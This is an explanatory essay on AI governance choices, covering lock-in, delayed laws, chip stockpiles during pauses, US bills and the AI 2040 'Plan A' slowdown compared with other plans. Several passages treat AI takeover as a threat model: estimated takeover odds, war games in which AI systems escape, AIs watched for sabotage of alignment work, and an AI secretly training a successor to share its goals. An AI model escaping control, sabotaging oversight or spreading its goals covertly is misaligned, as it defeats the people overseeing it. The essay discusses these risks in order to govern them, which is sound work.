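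For dangerous capabilities, the inability to recall a released model matters more than commercial dependence. An American AI developer reported in September 2026 that the latest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete software attacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. The committee adds that anyone can remove the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing power. Governments can still help hospitals and power companies repair their software, but they can no longer limit this ability to a few organisations.

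### Laws that take years to start

A government may have the legal power to act but lack the people and equipment to do so. It has to draft a law, pass it, hire inspectors, and agree on what they should measure. These steps take time even when nobody opposes them.

The European Union's AI Act shows how long it can take for a proposed law to apply. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* points out that it took over three years to pass. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, were due to start in August 2026. But *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The amendment took effect six days before the original deadline. The first systems will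 therefore become subject to these duties more than six and a half years after the Commission's proposal.

American proposals would also take time. Under the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, most measures would start 18 months after it became law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). That delay could be tolerable or disastrous, depending on which trend in AI progress continues. AI can now complete test tasks that take a person about a working week. If the length of those tasks doubles every 3.6 months, METR's latest figure, it would double five times in 18 months and reach 32 weeks. If it doubles about every seven months, as it did from 2019 to 2025, it would reach only about six weeks.

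If Congress passed the draft in June 2027, most of its measures would start 18 months later, in December 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder is several months before they would start. For someone who expects AGI around 2050, the delay would be minor.

International agreements also need a way to check compliance. The Centre for Future Generations notes that satellites can find large data centres but can't show whether the computers inside are training a harmless model or a dangerous one. Engineers would have to build equipment to distinguish the two without exposing company secrets, and rival governments would have to trust it. The verified US–China slowdown proposed in AI 2040 would depend on work like this.

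Governments can train inspectors and test verification equipment before deciding whether to use them. This would make a later agreement possible, and would waste relatively little money if nobody needed one. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that superintelligence might not make treaty negotiations much faster, so negotiators may have to start well before they need a treaty.

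### Chips that accumulate during a pause

A pause in AI training would give researchers more time to study safety, but it could also make progress more sudden afterwards. If companies kept buying chips during the pause, they could start much larger training runs as soon as it ended.

The Centre for Future Generations cites estimates that the computing power used for training has grown at least fourfold a year, and that algorithms have become about three times more efficient each year. Together, these make the effective computing power 12 times larger each year. Now suppose governments stop large training runs for two years, but both trends continue in the background. The first training run after the pause could use

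12 × 12 = 144

times the effective computing power of the last one before it. Without the pause, developers would have had the chance to study a model with 12 times as much before building one with 144 times as much.

No government has imposed a general pause on AI training, so nobody has observed the effects of one. The pause in nuclear testing that began in 1958 is a rough parallel. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing late that year, but their laboratories kept designing new weapons. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States soon followed. Countries conducted 178 nuclear tests in 1962, more than in any other year.

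The parallel isn't exact, and the 144-fold example is close to a worst case. Companies might buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for training, and algorithmic research would slow without large experiments. Two years of safety research might also be worth a more sudden restart.

How a pause in AI training ends matters as much as how long it lasts. Governments could limit chip purchases as well as training during the pause, or let the largest permitted training run grow gradually afterwards. Either policy would be easier to arrange before companies have stockpiled unused chips and their investors are demanding a return.

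### Small leads and joint restraint

Competition can also leave less time for caution. Suppose a company is two months ahead of its closest rival and wants to spend four months testing a new model. If the rival doesn't wait, the company will finish its tests two months behind. If both wait four months, the company keeps its lead. With a nine-month lead, it could run the tests even if the rival didn't wait, and still be five months ahead.

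The leading American AI companies were so closely matched at the end of 2025 that none could easily slow down alone. Close competition has advantages, since no single company can dictate terms to everyone else, but it makes restraint depend more on joint action.

Joint action by AI companies to slow development may be illegal. American competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce, because such agreements usually raise prices. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, arguing that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, September 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow exemption covering safety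 talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work need not wait for an exemption.

The lawsuit's claims are unproven, and publicly calling for the industry to slow down is very different from signing a contract to do so. But the lawsuit could make company lawyers nervous about even useful conversations. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the competition law experts who answered the question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

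Guidance on competition law could help companies share information about dangerous behaviour in their models. It would probably help less with an agreement to delay releases, which is much closer to what the law forbids. A government could avoid the problem by imposing the same delay on every company, since they would then be following the law rather than an agreement among themselves.

### The directive of June 2026 and the bills in Congress

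Early decisions can last because later officials copy them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that early technical standards and laws still shape the internet, and that the last significant international agreement on outer space has stayed almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. The paper suggests that today's rules on autonomous weapons could similarly affect how many drones countries build later.

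A much faster precedent came in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on national security grounds. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. On 12 June Anthropic announced that it had disabled both models for all customers, presumably because it couldn't reliably check their nationality.

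Within days, a group of cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the directive, arguing that it could help America's adversaries (ABC News, *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models*, 2026). The government lifted it on 30 June. Bove (2026) calls the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

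The restriction lasted less than three weeks, but some of its effects could last much longer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for clients, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls. The firm advises AI companies to consider whether they need systems to check users' nationality. Such systems would make the next restriction easier to impose and allow it to be more precise. Foreign governments have also learned that they could lose access to American models with little warning, which gives them a reason to use open-weight models or build their own.

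Congress may set more formal precedents. The table describes four proposals, none of which was law in early December 2026. The details of the first three come from Transformer's article, and those of the ban from *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026).

| Proposal | Main provisions | Effect on later choices |
|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act** | Lets the government block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards | Leaves the content of any standards for later |
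| **MONITOR Act** | Requires government approval before the release of an advanced model | Allows officials to stop a model before anyone can download it |
| **SAFE AI Act** (draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies and lets officials limit how fast capabilities grow | Builds the ability to inspect companies and slow them down |
| **Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act** | Outlaws superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pauses advanced AI development | Rules out superintelligence until Congress changes the law |

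The first three proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. The details could change many times, but a new regulator would have staff, a budget and relationships with companies, so it would probably outlast the Congress that created it.

Collingridge's dilemma applies most clearly to the ban. Hardly anyone's job or pension depends on superintelligence yet, so banning it may be politically easier now than at any later time. But nobody yet knows its benefits or exactly which systems would lead to it. Reason's article argues that the bill's definitions would cover AI that already exists. Representative Greg Casar, who introduced the bill with Senator Bernie Sanders, has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

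### Concentrated power and fixed values

Some people think most problems caused by superintelligence can wait. They argue that if the first superintelligent systems are hostile, other preparations will be useless, and if they are helpful, they can solve the remaining problems better than we can. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts this argument in many cases. For example, it may not be worth spending more to search for new drugs by hand if AI will soon do it much faster.

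The argument for leaving a problem to superintelligent systems fails when the problem arrives before they do. For example, a group could use AI to seize a government before superintelligence exists. Dictators currently need soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. If machines that obeyed every order replaced these people, a much smaller group could stay in power, and it would then control the superintelligent systems that were supposed to solve the problem.

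Economic growth could also turn a small lead into a large one. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between them never changes. The paper considers a case where growth keeps accelerating, with output at time t equal to e^(t²). If one economy is a single unit of time ahead of the other on this curve, the ratio between them is

e^((t+1)²) ÷ e^(t²) = e^(2t+1).

The ratio between the two economies is about 2.7 at the start, 20 after one unit of time and 148 after two, although both follow the same curve. The paper calls this a toy example, and real countries could trade, copy technology or run into shortages. The example shows why an early lead could matter much more in an explosive future than in a gradual one.

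Russia's territorial expansion is a historical example of a temporary advantage producing lasting gains. The country grew about 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because of better military technology. It lost that advantage over other powers but has kept much of the land. One concern in the paper is that whoever first builds industry in space could gain a similar advantage on a much larger scale.

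AI could also make a regime's values harder to change. A government that relies on people has to persuade each new generation, and its supporters may change their minds. If it used AI workers instead, it could save a copy of a perfectly loyal one and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies.

Some agreements are easier to reach before anyone knows who will win. Suppose the United States and China could agree that whichever develops superintelligence first will guarantee the other 20% of the resulting power and resources. A country with a 20% chance of winning everything might well prefer a guaranteed 20%, because losing completely would be terrible. Once one side has won, it no longer has a selfish reason to share.

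It would be hard to make the winner keep its promise. An agreement that depended on goodwill would be weakest when the loser needed it. The paper suggests that AI might eventually help enforce such commitments, but the technology doesn't exist yet, and it could also make a bad agreement permanent. Domestic limits on power may be more practical for now, because courts and legislatures can still enforce them. For example, a country could require several institutions to approve any change to the instructions of military AI.

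### Forecasts that change behaviour

Forecasts can also limit later choices by changing what people invest in, as Moore's Law did in the semiconductor industry. Companies treated it as a shared target, which helped them coordinate, but a firm that preferred slower progress would have fallen behind.

In the published version of Arthur's model, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), expectations make lock-in more likely. A hospital that expects technology A to win may choose it before it has a lead, because the hospital doesn't want to be left with a system nobody supports. If enough customers choose A for this reason, it wins.

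Forecasts of either fast or slow AI progress could have a similar effect. Investors who have paid for data centres because they expect AGI by 2030 will want to use them even if the case for caution gets stronger. Governments that believe AGI is decades away may not train inspectors, and would then be unprepared for a sudden takeoff. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so many could make the same mistake at once.

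Forecasters can state which decisions they assume in their forecasts, as the AI Futures Project now does. If they published only forecasts that encourage good behaviour, decision-makers would stop trusting the forecasts.

### Mistakes that become permanent

Acting early also carries risk, because an early rule can itself lock in a mistake. QWERTY was a reasonable solution to the problem Sholes had, but it would have been even harder to replace if a government had made it compulsory in 1880.

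The Centre for Future Generations argues that the chance to shape AI is disappearing, but also warns that the AI Act may be premature. The Act could commit European institutions to an approach that doesn't suit the way AI develops. It mostly doesn't cover power concentration, defence or labour market disruption.

Rules can also protect the companies that already dominate. If approval for a new model costs $10 million, a company with $20 billion in revenue can easily afford it, but a start-up with $15 million in the bank may give up. The approval process might be worth it for the most dangerous models, but it would leave fewer companies able to build them. Similarly, banning the release of powerful open weights prevents a step that can't be reversed, but makes everyone else more dependent on the few companies that control the best models. A government can't completely avoid both the dangers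 of powerful models and the concentration of control over them, so it has to judge which is worse at each level of capability.

Warnings that time to act is running out can also narrow the debate. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares texts by three groups: people who fear that AI will destroy humanity, people who want to accelerate it, and critics who focus on the harm it already does. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that each group tends to present its future as predetermined, which makes extreme responses, such as central control or almost no regulation, seem like the only realistic ones and leaves less room for democratic argument about where to use AI at all.

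Oldenburg and Papyshev analyse only one text from each group, so their study can't show how much these stories affected laws. One of the texts, from the critics' research institute, also fits their account poorly because it says people can reshape or reject AI. But the warning is useful. A lobbyist who says that Congress has six months to act may be right, or may just want Congress to pass a bill without scrutinising it. Legislators can ask what will become impossible after six months, and why.

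Croy points out that every decision opens some options and closes others, so counting options doesn't help. For example, once a model's weights are published, no one can recall them, but independent researchers can study the model for as long as they like. A better test is whether the remaining options include ones people are likely to need.

### Rules that people can correct

One reply to these objections is to give a rule an expiry date. A law requiring approval for advanced models could end after three years unless the legislature renewed it. Legislators would then have to look at the evidence again, and people who were unsure about the law might be more willing to try it.

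An expiry date on a law doesn't guarantee that legislators will review it seriously. In 2001 the US Congress put an expiry date on 16 of the surveillance provisions in the Patriot Act, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. By then, agencies had built their work around those powers. A useful law can also lapse because legislators are deadlocked over something else.

A review clause keeps a rule in force but requires someone to examine it regularly. The EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to consider every year whether to change the list of high-risk uses. Reviews work best when the law states in advance what would count as success or failure. For example, a law might require the regulator to justify keeping a licensing system if the first 100 applications reveal no serious problems.

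The EU has also shown that it can amend the AI Act faster than many people expected. The amendment that postponed the high-risk duties took effect less than two years after the Act itself. It also tightened the Act by banning AI tools that make fake nude images, according to *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (European Commission, December 2026). But two years could still be too long during a fast takeoff, and delaying a duty is easier than creating a new inspection system.

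Regulators could respond faster if a law let them adjust technical thresholds themselves. For example, the law might require security tests for models above a certain level of hacking ability and let the regulator update that level every six months. This would make the rule easier to correct but give unelected officials more power. The legislature could limit that power by letting either chamber cancel a change.

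AI developers can make their decisions easier to reverse by releasing models in stages. They could start with a few vetted partners, then offer the model to the public through their own servers, and publish the weights only after months of use. They can stop or go back at any stage before they publish the weights. Companies that use AI can keep an inventory of the models in their products, so that they can replace one without searching for it.

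Even a measure that is easy to cancel can do permanent harm. If a six-month delay keeps a good diagnostic tool out of hospitals, cancelling the delay later won't help the patients who needed the tool during those months. The delay might still be right for a model that could help criminals attack hospitals, but it would be hard to defend for a tool that only reads scans.

Anyone writing a temporary rule also has to decide whether it continues or lapses if nobody acts by its end date. It would make sense for a ban on publishing the weights of models with dangerous hacking abilities to continue, because weights released during a week of political deadlock could not be taken back. It would make more sense to let a rule lapse if it only limits which companies can sell ordinary office software, since the government could reinstate it if the problem returned.

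## Comparing plans that aim at different futures

People with opposite aims can support the same rule. America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, recommends technology that reveals where advanced chips are, to help keep them out of China. The AI Futures Project also wants governments to track chips, but its purpose is to let the United States and China prove to each other that they are keeping an agreement. A legislator voting on chip tracking needs to know which plan it would serve.

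The table briefly compares five plans by what future each aims at, what has to happen first, what it assumes and how it could fail. Two of the plans come from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that studies emerging technologies.

| Plan | Future it aims at | First step | Main assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan A** (AI Futures Project) | Superintelligence in 2040, built openly by many companies | The United States and China declare their chips and pause training | Each country can check what the other is doing | Regulators approve a dangerous model, or the deal collapses |
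| **AI Action Plan** (White House) | American leadership in AI | Fewer rules and faster permits for data centres | The country that leads can manage the risks as they appear | Rivals keep up, and nobody has time to test models properly |
| **Resilience** (Kapoor and Narayanan) | AI that spreads gradually through a society able to absorb shocks | Incident reporting and better defences | Defences can keep pace with attacks | AI improves too fast for institutions to adapt |
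| **Tool AI** (Foresight Institute) | Powerful AI that people direct | Limits on systems that are both highly capable and autonomous | Tools can provide most of the benefits | Someone turns the tools into an autonomous system |
| **Defensive technology** (Foresight Institute) | Many centres of power, all hard to attack | Money for vaccines, secure software and similar protection | Defence can be made cheaper than attack | An attack arrives before its defence |

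### Plan A, a verified slowdown

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a sequel to *AI 2027*, in July 2026. Thomas Larsen and five colleagues wrote it as a story with specific dates because they think most policy proposals prove unworkable once someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed. They recommend Plan A but don't expect governments to adopt it, and their predictions are about what would happen if governments did.

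In the story, AI is the biggest issue in the 2028 American election, and the next year the president proposes a joint slowdown to China. China accepts, partly because it is behind. According to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), a detailed guide to the scenario, chip makers and the owners of large data centres then declare their sales and purchases, and each country sends inspectors to the other. All new training stops, but companies can still sell access to their existing models.

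In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo explains a plan in which training restarts in 2030 under four principles. Governments first gain time by forbidding rapid, automated intelligence explosions. Companies publish nearly everything about how they train their models, but customers' conversations stay private. Because the research is public and the leaders are moving slowly, dozens of companies in many countries can catch up, so no single group controls all the best AI.

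Chips accumulate during a slowdown, so the last principle is that governments must be able to undo this progress if the deal fails. Under the plan, the United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, where the rival could seize or destroy them without bombing either country's cities. The chips also stop working unless the rival keeps sending them a code. The AI Futures Project calls this arrangement "mutually assured compute destruction".

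By 2035 AI matches top human experts in every field, and the countries stop making it more capable. Vast numbers of these AIs then work on alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend, while AIs from other companies watch them for signs of sabotage. If the problem is still unsolved in 2040, the pause can continue.

The plan relies more on inspection than on trust. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the computing power useful for AI progress is in large data centres, which are hard to hide. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that a secret project using the 1.5% of chips inspectors missed would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo estimates that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion. Without it, inspectors could still check that the machines were switched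 off, but then nobody could use them.

This would be a slowdown only compared with an intelligence explosion. In the story, the American economy grows by about 50% in 2032, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have jobs. Fees on chips and robots fund payments to every American adult of $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected growth of around 3.5% a year even after rapid progress, and Hamamoto reports that James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute considers 50% growth close to fantasy. The safety measures could work without such growth, but governments could not then afford the payments, and voters who had lost their jobs might turn against the deal.

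### The four alternatives

The same scenario sketches four other ways the United States could respond.

Under Plan D, companies race to automate AI research at nearly full speed and spend a small share of their resources on safety. This is the default if nobody intervenes. Under Plan C, the leading American company slows down for a month or more to work on safety, but not long enough to lose its lead over China. A variant called C+ uses domestic regulation to gain slightly more time. Plan B is to sabotage Chinese AI with cyberattacks or physical force to gain still more time, which risks a war. Under Plan S, frontier development stops for at least a few years, while people keep using existing models.

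Eli Lifland, one of the authors, compared the plans in a supplement, *Comparing Possible Plans*, from which Hamamoto reports these figures. Every column except the last gives Lifland's median estimates, assuming the United States starts attempting the plan in early 2029. The last column gives the range of five authors' estimates.

| Plan | Time from automated coder to AI that could seize control | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that the plan happens |
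|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A**: verified slowdown | 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| **B**: sabotage | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| **C+**: domestic regulation | 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| **C**: the leader slows down | 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| **D**: race | 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Under Plan A, the chance of avoiding a takeover is 30 percentage points higher than the chance of a great future. Lifland evidently thinks a lot could go wrong even if people keep control of AI, and one of the project's main concerns is that a few people would use it to rule everyone else.

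Lifland left Plan S out of these estimates, but the group is sympathetic to it and thinks it might be better than Plan A. Plan S is simpler, since a regulator with little expertise can more easily enforce a ban than judge whether a new model is safe. The group still prefers Plan A, mainly because it expects that a complete halt would collapse within about a decade. By then, researchers would have learned less about alignment than under Plan A, because they would have had only old models to study.

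### How much weight the odds can bear

80,000 Hours gives a 5–20% chance that something like Plan A happens, whereas the supplement gives 3–15%, perhaps for a narrower definition. Kokotajlo cites roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if Plan A goes ahead, which is hard to reconcile with the 19–30% chance of an AI takeover under Plan A implied by the authors' individual estimates in the supplement. They may not count every takeover as a total catastrophe, or Kokotajlo may have had a better implementation in mind.

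Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B, C and D. Estimates for the alternatives vary widely. Kokotajlo gives Plan D a 10% chance of avoiding a takeover, while Ryan Greenblatt gives it 55%. Someone who agrees with Greenblatt has much less reason to accept the drawbacks of a treaty than someone who agrees with Kokotajlo.

A plan that probably won't happen can still be worth promoting. Suppose a campaign makes Plan A one percentage point more likely and Plan D one point less likely. On Lifland's figures, the chance of a takeover is 28% under Plan A and 75% under Plan D, so the campaign lowers the overall chance by

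0.01 × (75 − 28) = 0.47 percentage points.

That would be an enormous benefit for one campaign, but the whole calculation rests on the 47-point gap, which is a guess.

The AI Futures Project has also run about 100 war games. In most, play started a few months before AI automated AI research, and the countries raced. Leaders often agreed to shut AI down, but usually after a system had escaped. About ten games started with the United States and China interested in something like Plan A, and these went much better on average. In one that failed, governments limited computing power without making research transparent. Safety research barely advanced, and a new administration then removed the limits.

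These games are useful for finding weaknesses in a plan, but they provide little evidence about how dangerous AI will be, because a player decides whether the AIs are hostile. If the organisers assume that both countries want an agreement, the games also can't show how likely one is.

### Disputes over Plan A

Kokotajlo thinks Plan A is most likely to fail because regulators approve a dangerous model, especially in the first years, when they have little experience. Critics have focused more on open research and on what happens if the deal collapses.

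Published research can't be taken back. A commenter on the *AI 2040* announcement argues that this is a reason to avoid total transparency while people are so unsure which policies are right. Another points out that someone could use newly published techniques to make existing open-weight models dangerous. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* argues instead that openness would let people find out what is dangerous and stop doing it. Kokotajlo adds that China is probably stealing American companies' methods already, so publishing them would give away less than it seems.

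That reply works for China but not for a terrorist group, which can't steal from an AI company as easily as a government can. A compromise would be to let foreign auditors bring their own AI into a data centre on a sealed device. The AI would inspect everything, report only whether the company had broken the rules, and then be destroyed with the device. Countries could stop these inspections later without having published anything. Engineers have not yet built the equipment.

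In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson doubts that countries would destroy each other's data centres. Davidson calculates that if the deal collapsed in 2033, the stockpiled chips would make an intelligence explosion about 25 times faster than without the deal, so one that would have lasted a year would take about two weeks. The victim of cheating would therefore have only days to respond. It would also know that the cheater would retaliate and both countries would lose their data centres. To prevent quick rebuilding, they would have to destroy chip factories and robots too, which by then would mean most of the physical economy.

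Kokotajlo expects that if the deal collapsed, the world would be no worse off than if there had been no deal, since safety research would have advanced in the meantime. This is plausible only if the countries destroy the new chips. Davidson would instead freeze chip production first and let AI improve slowly through better software. If this turned out to be a mistake, governments could allow more chips later, whereas persuading them to demolish valuable data centres would be much harder. But better algorithms can leak to secret projects and may produce AI whose reasoning people can't read. In *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research, Larsen (2026) accepts that a version that mainly limits chips could be easier to enforce.

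The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises a more practical problem, which is that the Plan A scenario has no agreed procedure for settling disputes over regulation. Each country regulates its own companies and complains if it dislikes what the other allows. A government would probably want a procedure for settling these disputes before it gave a rival the power to cripple its economy.

### Whether American rules should come first

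In the story, the United States doesn't seriously regulate AI until it has an agreement with China. Kokotajlo now thinks this is the wrong order. One reason is that his median forecast has AI research fully automated by the end of 2028, and the fictional deal comes in 2029. China may also take an American proposal more seriously if the United States has already restricted its own companies.

The usual objection to US limits on AI development is that China would catch up. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that these limits would slow China as well, because Chinese companies copy American methods and train their models on the outputs of American ones. Chinese companies could still narrow the gap, since they also do their own research.

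The project suggests four policies. The simplest is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. It could later let them use 5% of it to improve their models, while at least 70% went to customers and 25% to safety research. Companies would have to publish the safety research, so there would be little point in disguising work on more capable models as safety research. Another option is to let companies use AI for research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.

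The most ambitious policy is a limit on risk, with independent assessors estimating how likely each company is to cause an existential catastrophe. The project gives 1% a month as an example. With three companies, the chance of getting through a month safely is about 97%, and the chance of getting through 17 months is

0.97¹⁷ ≈ 60%.

So companies could obey the rule perfectly and still have a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe. The project proposes this limit only because it thinks a full-speed takeoff could carry a 75% risk. A legislator who thinks the risk is far lower would have no reason to accept it, and one who agrees with the project might reasonably prefer a ban.

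### What the US–China talks have produced

The two governments have at least started to talk. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* reports that, after a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China, in its account, said AI should stay "always under human control".

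US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement.

An incident channel could help the two governments avoid a misunderstanding after an AI-assisted attack. But it is a much smaller concession than letting foreign inspectors into data centres, and in the scenario's sketches of Plans B and C, negotiations fail because the United States refuses to let them in. The talks make the early steps towards Plan A more plausible, but they are weak evidence that either country would accept the whole plan by 2029.

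Kokotajlo thought in July that Chinese leaders probably didn't take loss of control very seriously and believed time was on their side. They might want a deal if they concluded they could not catch up. Being ahead, by contrast, makes American leaders less willing to stop. Smuggling is another obstacle, since China could not prove it was complying if it didn't know where all its chips were.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, recommends using the dialogue to draft joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of checking compliance. Both would be useful even without a slowdown treaty, and they would have some support within the industry. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination.

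Keeping an agreement could be as hard as reaching one. Plan A has to last 11 years, from 2029 to 2040. The START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. Astral Codex Ten points out that the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. In both cases, governments changed their minds about much more than weapons.

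### Leading through faster development

America's AI Action Plan treats AI as a race that the United States has to win. It recommends removing federal rules that slow AI down, and considering a state's AI laws when deciding how much AI-related funding it gets. It would speed up permits for data centres, power plants and chip factories, and encourage companies to release open-weight models. Abroad, the government would help allies buy complete packages of American chips, models and software, and enforce export controls against China more strictly.

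The case for this is partly economic. AI can't improve a hospital that has no access to it, and electricity shortages and slow permits can delay useful products just as safety laws can. The White House also expects other countries to build on whichever technology is best and most available. If that technology is Chinese, American officials will have less influence over its standards and security.

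For safety, the plan recommends research on understanding and controlling AI systems, government tests of frontier models for national security risks, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA that someone could use to make a pathogen. It also proposes retraining workers who lose their jobs to AI. But it sets no limit on how fast AI may improve, and no point at which the government would stop a company from continuing.

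The plan therefore works best if dangers appear gradually enough for officials to find and fix them. In a fast takeoff, a company could train several new models before the government had finished testing the first. Moving faster may also add little to America's lead if Chinese companies can copy the results. The plan's support for open-weight models makes copying easier, though it also gives allies an alternative to Chinese models.

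A government can change course when a specific danger alarms it, as the same administration did with its June directive on Anthropic's models. Kokotajlo takes the directive as an encouraging sign that officials can act quickly. A government committed to speed could prepare more precise emergency powers than that directive and still aim to lead.

### Making society more resilient

Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to prepare for harm without trying to control who can build powerful AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they define resilience as acting now to improve society's ability to deal with unexpected developments. Some of their policies, such as protecting a free press and fair labour markets, have little to do with AI and would help a country cope with many kinds of shock.

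Other policies would help people notice problems early. Companies would have to report serious incidents, the law would protect employees who expose dangers, and governments would hire more technical experts. Governments would also encourage defenders to use AI, for example by helping software developers find and fix flaws before criminals exploit them.

Kapoor and Narayanan think defences often work better outside the model. An AI asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the user is a salesperson or a fraudster. An email provider can see that someone has sent the same message to 50,000 strangers, and a bank can delay a suspicious payment. These protections would still work if the fraudster switched to another model or wrote the email by hand.

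Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that restrictions on powerful AI would last. They also object that limiting it to a few trusted organisations would make society depend heavily on those organisations. If almost every hospital used one of two approved models, a single flaw could affect them all. Plan A's designers also worry about concentration, so they want dozens of companies to catch up. But this would happen under close control of chips and training, which Kapoor and Narayanan would probably consider drastic.

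Resilience is weakest against harms that arrive suddenly or are much easier to cause than to prevent. Kokotajlo is not very worried about most criminal misuse, because defenders will usually have more money and better AI, but he makes an exception for biological weapons. One group could release a pathogen in an afternoon, but vaccinating a country takes months. Resilience policies would also do little to stop a company's AI from secretly training its successor to share its goals, unless an employee or an auditor noticed.

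### Tool AI and defensive technology

The Foresight Institute published its two paths to show that there are more choices than racing or stopping. It presents both as plausible futures and doesn't recommend one over the other.

The tool-AI path draws on the work of Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute. Aguirre argues that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high intelligence, broad abilities and autonomy. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins is very good at one job, but does nothing until a scientist uses it. A self-driving car is autonomous, but can't switch to hacking computers. Aguirre would let companies keep building systems like these, but would cap the computing power they can use to train and run a model. He would also make developers legally responsible for harm from systems that combine all three properties.

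This path aims for new medicines and materials without artificial workers that could replace or overpower people. Governments would need to act soon, because companies are already selling general-purpose agents. This path would also give up some benefits. For example, a hospital might want an agent that can handle an unusual case overnight, but it would be much less useful if a person had to approve every step.

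The line between a tool and an agent is also hard to enforce. A programmer can turn a model that only answers questions into a simple agent with a few lines of code that repeatedly prompt it for the next step and carry out its answer. A cap on computing power is easier to check, but it would have to fall as algorithms improved, because systems could then do the same things with less computing power.

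The defensive path follows what Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls "d/acc". The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised or democratic, among other things, and "acc" stands for acceleration. Supporters of d/acc want to speed up technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over them. Examples include air filters that remove viruses, software that can be mathematically proven free of certain flaws, and tools that help people check claims online.

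Like Kapoor and Narayanan's policies, these would be useful in almost any future. A good air filter protects against ordinary flu as well as an engineered virus. But private companies may invest too little in them, because much of the benefit goes to people who never pay. Governments would have to fund them, and the work would have to start well before an attack.

Some threats may have no good defence, and Buterin doesn't rely on defence alone. In January 2025 he suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency. Large AI chips would need weekly permission from international bodies to keep running, much as Plan A's chips need codes from a rival country. So even a plan built around decentralisation may need central control over computing power in an emergency, and somebody would have to decide who could use it.

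### If progress stalls or the benefits come late

Plans also have to make sense if AI stops improving quickly on its own. One reader of Astral Codex Ten wished Plan A's designers had thought more about a future in which recursive self-improvement stalls. Another objected that if no intelligence explosion is coming, slowing AI would delay useful inventions for nothing.

Davidson thinks Plan A could even make such a world more dangerous. A shortage of computing power might otherwise have prevented an intelligence explosion, but Plan A allows an enormous build-up of chips, which could make one possible if the deal later collapsed.

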